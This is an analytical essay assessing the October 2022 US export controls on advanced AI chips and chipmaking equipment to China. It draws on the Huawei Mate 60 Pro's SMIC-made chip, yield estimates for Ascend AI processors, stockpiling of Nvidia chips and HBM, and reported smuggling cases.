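# Did the October 2022 US chip controls on China work? The evidence from the Huawei Mate 60, stockpiles and smuggling

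## What the controls restricted and what would count as success

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and of the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the rules under President Joe Biden and has revised them several times since. Analysts have argued over the results almost from the start, especially since August 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they judge the rules by different goals or credit the October 2022 controls with the effects of other rules.

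### The chip and the machines behind it

An AI chip is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Training a large AI model consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying big tables of numbers, and no single chip is fast enough to do it alone. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging partial results. Training speed therefore depends on both the arithmetic speed of each chip and the speed of the links between chips, called the interconnect. Compute is the usual word for the total computing power a developer has for training and running models.

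The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading AI chips but own no chip factories. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, which prints many copies of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Each copy is called a die once it is cut out. In leading AI chips, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die supply it with data. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and labels it with a number, such as 14 nanometers (nm), 7 nm or 5 nm. Smaller numbers mean denser transistors. China's leading contract chipmaker is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

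A chip factory runs on machines that lay down thin films, print circuit patterns with light, etch them and inspect the result. The printing step, called lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV) in its older form and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) in its newer one. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. American companies are strong in most of the other steps. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, names Applied Materials and Lam Research for process tools, KLA for inspection, and Cymer for the light sources in lithography machines.

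Washington could restrict both AI chips and the factories that make them because both depended on American technology. Gregory Allen's October 2022 CSIS paper, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, identified four chokepoints: AI chip designs, chip design software, chipmaking machines, and the components inside those machines. By one brokerage's estimate, Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, partly because so much AI software runs on its CUDA programming platform. Three companies with most of their staff in the United States led the market for design software. Every advanced chip factory used American machines, many of which need the vendor's engineers on site to keep them running.

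The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Because TSMC uses American machines and software, BIS can forbid it from making a restricted chip for a Chinese customer.

### The two halves of the October 2022 controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips that reached both of two thresholds. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, sets the first at 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip reaches this with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second threshold was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting traffic in both directions. Selling such a chip to China now required a license, and BIS would review applications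 with a presumption of denial. Allen called this a ban in practice. He interpreted the interconnect threshold as an attempt to restrict data-center chips but not the powerful processors in game consoles, which work singly.

Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, it also left a gap that Nvidia used within weeks. Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip at the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second (a score of 4,992, just over the threshold) and has a 600 GB/s interconnect. For China, Nvidia offered the A800, with the same arithmetic speed and a 400 GB/s interconnect. In 2023 it modified its newer H100 in the same way. The resulting H800 kept the H100's roughly 990 trillion operations per second, more than three times the threshold, but its interconnect was cut from 900 GB/s to 400. Both China versions fell below the interconnect threshold, so for about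 a year Chinese companies could legally buy chips that calculated as fast as the ones BIS had banned. The slower links were a handicap in training runs across thousands of chips, but a much smaller one in other uses.

For chipmaking equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to send a short list of advanced film-deposition machines anywhere in China. A far broader control, based on end use, required a license to supply any item under US jurisdiction that the supplier knew would help make advanced chips at a factory in China. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the cut-off for logic chips, which do calculations, as 16 or 14 nm and below. For memory chips, the cut-offs are 18 nm for DRAM and 128 layers for NAND flash. License applications for Chinese-owned factories faced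 a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge those for foreign-owned factories case by case. BIS also required licenses for parts going to Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines.

BIS also restricted US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents and American companies. From October 12, 2022, they needed a license to support advanced chip production in China, for example by servicing a factory's machines, even if the goods involved fell outside US jurisdiction.

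The weak point of an end-use control is that it depends on what the seller knows. Most machines that make 14 nm chips can also make older or newer ones. CSIS's 2023 paper *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports, citing industry sources, that factories sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment from one of these generations to the next. For many common types of machine, a seller with no specific knowledge of a forbidden use did not have to apply for a license.

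### What Washington wanted

BIS said the rule was meant to keep advanced computing away from China's military modernization, nuclear weapons development, intelligence work and surveillance, but it applied the rule to every buyer in China. Allen traced this broad scope to earlier failures. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers, but the centers kept getting them through shell companies.

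Allen's list of aims is blunter than the official one, and later writers have mostly used his. He thought the administration was trying to cut the Chinese AI industry off from high-end chips, stop Chinese companies from designing substitutes with American software, stop Chinese factories from making them on American machines, and stop Chinese toolmakers from using American components to build replacements for those machines.

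The four aims depend on one another. In September 2022, when only the restrictions on Nvidia and AMD were public, critics objected that the policy would give Chinese chip designers the revenue they had lacked by shifting Nvidia's Chinese sales to them. Allen thought this reasoning was sound but incomplete, because the revenue would do those designers little good if nobody could manufacture their chips. The case for restricting chips therefore depends heavily on the restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

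He also argued that Washington, which had traditionally tried to stay two generations of chipmaking ahead of China, now wanted to push China back from where it already stood. His evidence was that the rule denied SMIC's 14 nm line machines, even older ones, along with spare parts and servicing. In 2023 he described the goal as a return, as far as possible, to a level before 14 nm, but BIS wrote only of limiting China's abilities. A single advanced production line still running in Shanghai would mean the controls had failed if the aim was rollback, but not if the aim was only to limit those abilities.

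### The rules before and after

Much of what people attribute to October 2022 belongs to some other date.

- May 2019: the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which names organizations that may receive controlled goods only under license.
- May and August 2020: the department extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which lost TSMC as its manufacturer. Its revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021, by CSIS's figures. In the same year the Dutch government reportedly agreed, informally, to keep EUV machines out of China.
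- December 2020: SMIC joined the Entity List, but the presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, and few machines fit that description.
- October 2022: BIS issued the controls described above.
- July and September 2023: Japan, and then the Netherlands, began to control exports of advanced chipmaking machines. Dutch companies had until January 1, 2024 to finish deliveries that already had licenses.
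- October 2023: BIS dropped the interconnect test, which ended legal sales of the A800 and H800.
- December 2, 2024: BIS added HBM, more machines and more Chinese companies. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *U.S. Allies’ Export Controls*, count this among four far-reaching updates from Biden's last months.
- April 2025: the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. It reversed itself three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
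- December 2025 and January 2026: President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS began to consider applications one by one.
- November 19, 2026: an interim final rule took effect, meaning one that applies while BIS still collects comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licenses for chips going to data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and it tightens sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion. The cut-off, in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), works out at roughly 760 H100s.

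The H200 decision weakens the original policy most. The chip matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory, so it would have exceeded both of the 2022 thresholds by a wide margin. Few H200s reached China at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on July 14, 2026 that exports had been "minimal". By then Beijing had also become an obstacle. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the first deliveries arrived in August under import licenses that Beijing granted individually, and each buyer had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland.

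Sales then picked up and stopped again. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to October 25, and that it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures are consistent only if Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs.

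Licenses are an even poorer guide to deliveries. Records released by a House committee on November 19 show approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) could not establish how many arrived. If Chinese developers lack H200s at the end of 2026, Beijing's import policy is part of the reason.

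### Three questions and a missing comparison

Verdicts on the controls differ on three questions. The first is whether China can make advanced chips itself. One working 7 nm chip proves that it has the skill, but doesn't establish how many it can make or at what yield (the share of dies on a wafer that work). Volume matters more for AI than for phones because AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line, use much larger dies, so each wafer holds fewer of them and a defect wastes more silicon.

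Foreign chips can still reach China through legal sales, stockpiling before a deadline, or diversion, which means redirecting legally exported chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. To count how many arrive, analysts often convert different models into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak arithmetic speed of one H100.

The third question is whether any shortage holds back China's AI developers. This is closest to BIS's stated aim but hardest to judge from outside, since a strong Chinese model might reflect plentiful chips, clever engineering or compute rented abroad. The three questions can have different answers. For example, Chinese chipmakers could thrive on orders that Nvidia may no longer fill while Chinese AI developers go short of chips.

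Evidence of Chinese progress is easy to find on all three, but it only shows how China has changed since October 2022. The effect of the controls is the gap between China as it is and China as it would have been without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's compute triples in three years under export controls. That growth alone doesn't show whether the controls worked. If compute would otherwise have grown tenfold, the controls left the country with 70 percent less than it would have had. If it would have tripled anyway, they had no effect.

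Nobody can observe how China's chip and AI industries would have developed without the controls, and it is debatable whether they would now be further ahead or further behind. Chinese AI companies would have kept buying Nvidia's best chips, and SMIC would have kept its American suppliers. But Chinese chip designers would also have kept competing with Nvidia in a market it dominated. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* that the controls drove Beijing to commit more heavily to subsidized chip development. If they are right, the controls caused some of China's progress, and that progress should count against the controls.

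The timing weakens that argument, at least for the 2022 rule, because China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014. Allen found that self-sufficiency in chips became a top national security priority after 2018, following US action against the telecoms company ZTE. By May 2021, the memory maker YMTC had reportedly kept more than 800 people working for two years on replacing American suppliers. Earlier American controls may well have set off the drive, but the October 2022 controls can at most have sped it up.

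A fair comparison also has to leave the other rules in place. Without the October 2022 controls, Huawei still could not use TSMC, and China would still have no EUV machines. YMTC shows how hard it can be to attribute an effect to one rule. The company gave up plans for a 232-layer memory chip, which Allen counted as a case of pushing Chinese technology back. But in December 2022 BIS had put YMTC on the Entity List, with a blanket ban much stricter than anything in the October rule.

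Analysts rely on indirect measures, such as comparing SMIC's output with its earlier plans or its pace with that of the leading chipmakers. Each comparison depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the controls. Comparing SMIC with the leaders, for instance, means assuming that it would have kept up with them, which it had never done. SMIC reached 14 nm five to eight years after Intel, depending on whether one counts from its first commercial production in 2019 or from mass production in 2022.

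## The chip in the Huawei Mate 60 Pro and three readings of it

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale on August 29, 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. Less than a week later, one of the phones reached the Ottawa laboratory of TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study how they were made. Huawei had designed the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000S, and features on its die suggested that SMIC had manufactured it.

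The die measured 107 mm², about 2 percent larger than that of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made for Huawei on its 5 nm process in 2020. The new chip's transistors and wires were closer together than on SMIC's 14 nm chips but farther apart than on 5 nm chips, and the analysts concluded that SMIC had used a 7 nm process. They labeled it N+2 because its basic circuit blocks were smaller than those of N+1, SMIC's earlier 7 nm process. In *Huawei Strikes Back*, Hutcheson judged the chip to be two to two and a half generations behind Apple's and Samsung's.

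SMIC's earlier work on 7 nm chips limits what the Mate 60 Pro's chip can show about the October 2022 controls. According to Gregory Allen's October 2023 paper for CSIS, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 at the latest, and possibly a year earlier. Those were bitcoin-mining chips, which are easier to make because they lack the dense on-chip memory of a phone processor. SMIC had also been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. China therefore already had 7 nm production when BIS wrote the rules, and the open question was whether the rules would freeze that production or push it back.

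The phone was more direct evidence that an older rule had failed. Since 2020 the foreign direct product rule has barred companies from using American machines to make chips for Huawei without a license, regardless of when they bought the machines. Allen thought SMIC had broken the rule. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said only that SMIC had "potentially" violated US law.

### Printing 7 nm features without EUV

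The most capable DUV machines use 193 nm light and can print lines as close as about 80 nm apart, measured from center to center, in a single exposure. The finest wires on N+2 are only about 40 nm apart, according to measurements in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). To print wires this close together, SMIC builds up a layer's pattern in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning.

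In the simplest version, the chipmaker splits the pattern between two masks, the stencils that shape the light, and exposes the wafer once through each, so that the second set of lines falls in the gaps left by the first. In another version, the chipmaker prints ridges 80 nm apart, coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each ridge, and then removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls in place of each ridge, which halves the spacing to 40 nm. A second round would halve it again. Further exposures cut the lines to length.

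TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm products without EUV, as Dick James points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, so SMIC was following a known route. The route is slow, though, because a 7 nm process takes 34 steps with DUV and nine with EUV, according to ASML figures reported by TrendForce. Each pass has to line up with earlier ones to within a few nanometers and adds another chance of a defect.

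### Failing, leaking or holding

The harshest verdict came two weeks after the launch, when Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing."

They started with the quality of the chip. The Kirin 9000S, made by SMIC, has a small processor core licensed from the British company Arm. The same core appears in a 2022 Qualcomm chip that Samsung made on a 4 nm process, so comparing the two cores comes close to comparing the two factories. The cores performed about equally well for the power they used. They thought this was partly because Samsung's yield was poor and SMIC's was good.

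They argued that little stood in the way of SMIC expanding 7 nm production. They alleged that SMIC was buying machines "for 28nm" that also work for 7 nm, and using them for 7 nm. The rules also did not stop ASML from selling China the DUV model that TSMC had used to raise its own 7 nm output above 100,000 wafers a month.

They based their capacity estimate on what they had heard, that SMIC's first 7 nm factory would have 15 advanced DUV machines by mid-2024. They assumed that each machine would make 165 exposures an hour, half of ASML's advertised rate, and that each wafer would need 60 exposures. That gives about 30,000 wafers a month, but only if the machines never stop. At a 50 percent yield, they wrote, this would be enough for over 10 million dies a year of the size used in Nvidia's H100.

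The allegation about the 28 nm machines rested on unnamed sources, and people in the industry gave Allen conflicting answers. One told him that diversion of materials and spare parts was "rampant". Others said the rumors about complete machines were entirely false. A year later, SemiAnalysis's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described something more concrete, an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between two SMIC buildings. One building was on the Entity List, while the other could import machines for older chips. The track would make an end-use rule very hard to enforce, since a supplier could truthfully say that its machine was going to the unrestricted building. Its existence doesn't prove that restricted wafers used those machines.

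Allen agreed that the October 2022 controls had failed to set SMIC back, but he put more weight on timing. SMIC had offered 14 nm production since 2019 and already owned nearly all the machines it needed for 7 nm. It had bought heavily before and after the US added it to the Entity List in December 2020. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC. After the 2022 rules cut its advanced lines off from American suppliers, it could still buy from Dutch and Japanese ones for most of another year. China's imports of chipmaking machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from those two countries.

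Some of Allen's sources also described leaks in the controls, saying that South Korean firms were supplying spare parts and maintenance and that SMIC was buying American equipment through shell companies. If SMIC was relying mainly on its stockpile, the controls should hurt it more as its machines wear out and it tries to expand, but not if it could keep buying through intermediaries. Allen could not tell how much stockpiling and leaks each contributed, and he asked for better intelligence on the question.

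He also warned against concluding that the controls were strategically useless, although Chinese progress showed that they had missed some of their goals. SMIC still needed American technology, and industry experts told him that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced machine used in a 7 nm factory. Washington therefore still had leverage, if its allies joined in.

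Allen's argument from cost is weaker. The controls make advanced chips expensive for China, but by his own arithmetic $4.2 billion a year would pay for 35,000 7 nm wafers a month at $10,000 each, and Beijing was then preparing a new $40 billion chip fund. He also makes a subtler argument, taken from the technology writer Ben Thompson, that China could instead use the years it spends pushing foreign machines to make 7 nm chips to build an all-Chinese production line, starting with simpler chips.

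Raimondo's defense of the policy changed. On September 19, 2023, she told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the phone had upset her and that the only good news was the lack of evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale", according to the transcript. Two weeks later she told senators that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" and that she needed "different tools" for enforcement (Fortune, 2023). By April 2024 she was treating the chip as good news. *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'* (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024) reports an interview in which she said the chip was "years behind" American technology, and Quartz quotes her conclusion that "the export controls are working".

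Outside the government, Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch made the fuller case for doubting that SMIC could make the chip in volume, in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. SMIC had so far made 7 nm chips only in limited quantities. Multi-patterning ties up each machine for several passes and could push the yield as low as 15 percent. Schleich and Reinsch expected production to be unprofitable and Huawei to ship only a limited number of phones. TSMC was already making 3 nm chips for the iPhone 15 Pro.

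The doubts about scale soon proved wrong for phones. One of Allen's sources put SMIC's capacity for 14 nm and 7 nm chips at 35,000 wafers a month, about a third of it for 7 nm. With Allen's figures of 550 phone chips per wafer and a 50 percent yield, that third would produce about 39 million working chips a year. Huawei expected to sell roughly 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023. In April 2024 it launched the Pura 70 line, which also had an advanced processor, although experts had thought the Mate 60 Pro might be a one-off (Lim 2024, *Huawei reportedly keeps getting advanced chips*). Two more generations of Kirin processors on N+2 followed the Mate 60 Pro's.

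SMIC was indeed "years behind", but that is poor evidence that the October 2022 controls worked, because it had been years behind before any of the rules existed. The main obstacle to its catching up was the lack of EUV machines, which the Dutch government had been withholding since about 2020.

### How many dies worked

AI chips, with their much larger dies, are a harder test of SMIC's process than phone chips. If defects land on a wafer at random, the share of dies that escape them all is

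yield = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. Because area sits in the exponent, yield falls steeply as dies get larger.

Patel and colleagues had heard that D was about 0.14, roughly twice that of TSMC's 5 nm and 6 nm processes. For the Kirin 9000S, with an area of 1.07 cm², this gives a yield of exp(−0.15), or 86 percent. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. The yield for each die would be 39 percent at the same D.

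Allen's sources put SMIC's yield at roughly 50 percent. If they meant the phone chip, D must have been about 0.65, and the yield for the Ascend die would be about 1 percent. The table also includes Schleich and Reinsch's low case and a later press report, covered by TrendForce, that four out of five Ascend 910B chips were defective. The 910B's die is assumed to be the same size as the 910C's.

| Starting point | Defects per cm² | Phone chip (107 mm²) | Ascend die (665 mm²) |
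|---|---|---|---|
| Defect density heard by Patel and colleagues, 2023 | 0.14 | 86% | 39% |
| Reported 20% yield for the Ascend 910B | 0.24 | 77% | 20% |
| 50% yield from Allen's sources, 2023 | 0.65 | 50% | 1% |
| 15% low case, CSIS, 2023 | 1.77 | 15% | under 0.01% |

SemiAnalysis's figure of 10 million dies depends heavily on defect density. The H100's die measures 814 mm² and about 60 fit on a wafer, so 30,000 wafers a month would hold about 22 million dies a year. At that size, SemiAnalysis's own defect density gives a yield of 32 percent rather than 50, or about 7 million good dies. At 0.65 defects per cm², the same factory would produce only about 110,000. Allen's estimate that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year "even at low yields" is also hard to reconcile with the 50 percent yield his sources gave him.

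Later reports on the Ascend chips support the lower estimates of defect density. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted that the 910B's yield was as low as 20 percent, because production would then make no financial sense. But even a 20 percent yield implies a defect density well below 0.65 per cm². In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40 percent for the 910C, up from earlier levels, according to Tsai and Li in the trade paper DIGITIMES Asia. That is almost exactly the yield that SemiAnalysis's 2023 figure implies. The match may be partly luck, because SMIC had had another year and a half to improve and many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

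The formula also omits several factors, some of which would raise the estimated yield and others lower it. It counts every die with a defect as lost, but an AI chip consists largely of repeated cores, and its maker can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip. If Huawei could sell every Ascend die with no more than one defect, the yield would rise from 39 to 76 percent at SemiAnalysis's defect density, and from 1 to 7 percent at the density implied by Allen's sources. The 76 and 7 percent figures are upper limits, since some defects hit parts that a chip cannot work without. Real defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies free of defects than random scatter would.

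But a die free of defects can still run too slowly or use too much power. Parametric yield is the share of defect-free dies that meet the speed and power requirements. Patel and colleagues said they did not know this figure, though they considered it the more important number. They inferred that it was good because users on Chinese forums found little difference between individual phones, which suggested that Huawei didn't have to accept marginal chips. By October 2024, SemiAnalysis was reporting rumors of poor parametric yields, especially on large dies.

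This could reconcile the two 2023 figures. If 86 percent of the phone dies were free of defects and 58 percent of those ran well enough to sell, the overall yield would be 50 percent. The true defect density would then be 0.14, and the 1 percent yield estimate for the Ascend die would be far too low.

Huawei's later design choices suggest that large dies remained a problem. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut the logic dies from about 665 to 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. At 0.14 defects per cm², that change alone would raise the yield from 39 to 57 percent. SMIC's capacity has kept growing. SemiAnalysis later estimated it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and called the estimate conservative.

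### The forecast of a true 5 nm chip

SemiAnalysis also predicted in 2023 that, if the restrictions stayed as they were, Huawei and SMIC would have a "true 5nm based chip in 2025 or 2026", a period that has now arrived. It named the process, N+3, and set a density threshold of more than 130 million transistors per square millimeter. It calculated that doing without EUV would add only about 20 percent to the total cost of processing a wafer, before accounting for any loss of yield.

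SMIC's N+3 process arrived on time but was not dense enough to meet the bar. Huawei used it for the Kirin 9030, the processor in its Mate 80 phones of late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes the process as a scaled-up version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Epoch AI puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, 13 percent below the bar. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million at SemiAnalysis's laboratory, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process.

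N+3 was still a real advance, with basic circuit blocks about 18 percent smaller than N+2's. That implies N+2 packed roughly 93 million transistors into a square millimeter, so SMIC covered a little over half the distance to SemiAnalysis's bar in about two years. To do this, SMIC had to space its finest wires 32.5 nm apart, which requires two rounds of the ridge technique instead of one. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* quotes a TechInsights analyst who expected "significant yield challenges" as a result.

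Performance has not kept up with density. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performed about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core did 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs and part from the manufacturing process.

SemiAnalysis's forecast was conditional and the condition was not met, so the miss doesn't mean SemiAnalysis was wrong about the October 2022 controls. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, and the grace period for Dutch deliveries ran out on January 1, 2024. Those changes may have kept SMIC from reaching the last 13 percent. SemiAnalysis may also have underestimated how hard 5 nm is without EUV, in which case the older Dutch ban was mostly responsible for the shortfall.

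SemiAnalysis has partly moved away from its 2023 verdict. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that the controls had slowed China's progress but needed better enforcement, and they put the gap in advanced logic chips at about five years. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimeter, which would match TSMC's 5 nm process from 2020. They expect that step to be harder, slower and more expensive than the last one.

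## How many chips reached China through stockpiling and smuggling

Besides getting advanced chips from SMIC, Chinese companies bought foreign chips and memory legally before bans took effect, ordered chips from foreign factories through front companies, and smuggled in finished servers. Press reports often don't distinguish between these, but better enforcement could have stopped only the last two. Legal stockpiling results from how Washington writes and times its rules. Smuggling can also keep supplying chips until someone closes the route, whereas a stockpile runs down.

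### Buying before the deadline

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter rules. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. BIS ended legal sales of the A800 and H800 in October 2023, so probably less than $5 billion worth arrived.

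ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts actual purchases at about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which together match the arithmetic speed of 155,000 H100s. In the two years before October 2022, when Chinese companies could buy the A100 freely, they bought about 198,000 of them, equal to 62,000 H100s. On these figures, China bought two and a half times as much computing power from Nvidia in roughly the first year of the controls as in the two years before. The controls allowed this increase but did not cause it, since demand for AI chips soared worldwide after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

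Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which BIS had left out of the October 2022 controls. When BIS announced restrictions on December 2, 2024, it did not require full compliance until December 31. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly in all, and that other suppliers and methods of shipment brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had won little business from Western AI chip designers, and the press had reported for months that the rule was coming. The new rule did not yet forbid these sales, although supplying stacks to Huawei through Chinese buyers may have violated older rules on that company.

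### Dies from TSMC and the shortage of memory

Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis. TSMC could not legally make chips for Huawei after 2020, so the orders had to be placed in another company's name. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after one of Sophgo's chips was found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

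These orders would have been illegal even without the October 2022 controls, so they are mainly a failure to enforce the 2020 rule. They also make Huawei's output a poor measure of SMIC's. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei relied on the TSMC dies to make Ascend chips through 2024 and 2025, and would have made far fewer without them. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei has also kept using TSMC for network switches and a 5 nm data-center processor, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity free for AI chips.

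Each Ascend 910C needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The TSMC dies were enough for 1.45 million chips (2.9 million ÷ 2), and the foreign memory was enough for about 1.6 million (13 million ÷ 8). SMIC could make more dies, but China had no comparable source of memory. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C. Huawei's output would then fall from 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 to roughly 300,000 in 2026, whereas with unlimited memory it could have passed 5 million.

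In 2025 SemiAnalysis concluded that export controls had been "effective" in limiting Chinese chip production, though it had called them a failure in 2023. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one was about logic chips, and in 2025 the firm still expected SMIC to produce millions of Ascend dies. The situation had changed for memory, mostly because of the December 2024 rule. The October 2022 controls did restrict machines for making advanced DRAM, which may have slowed CXMT. But by the end of 2024 CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of equipment and was only a couple of years behind the leaders in ordinary memory.

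SemiAnalysis's forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 depends on more than Huawei's production. Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 653,000 of its 805,000 chips for 2025 were to be 910Cs. If a 910B uses half as much memory as a 910C, the chips from those two years would use roughly 8 or 9 million stacks. For the forecast to hold, other chip designers or packaging losses would have to account for most of the remaining 4 or 5 million. The forecast also assumed no smuggling, although SemiAnalysis had itself exposed how two Asian companies got around the rule by supplying China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. It thought that particular trade had stopped.

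### The smuggling cases

Smuggling of finished chips usually starts when a company outside China orders servers and says it will use them itself. It then has them repackaged and sends them to China through brokers. Reselling them inside China is legal, so dealers there can advertise fairly openly.

The largest criminal case follows this pattern. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes an indictment that a Manhattan court unsealed in March 2026. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The indictment does not name the company, but the press has identified it as Supermicro. Prosecutors have not accused the company of wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026).

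According to the indictment, the three men had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm put them into unmarked boxes for China. To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance team, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. They later set up some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

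The intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, a figure that news stories often give as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors give a specific figure only for servers diverted over a few weeks in April and May 2025, worth at least $510 million, though they also allege that most of the servers went to China. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026). He thereby admitted that the conspiracy existed, but the full amount remains unproved. Liaw denies the charges. His trial is due in March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when the court unsealed the indictment.

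The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is much weaker. It comes largely from a gap between import records and a count of chips in data centers, mainly in Malaysia. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's own inspections located about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could have been smuggled, but they could also be at sites that weren't counted or in unopened crates. According to a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025), which cites the New York Times, US officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center.

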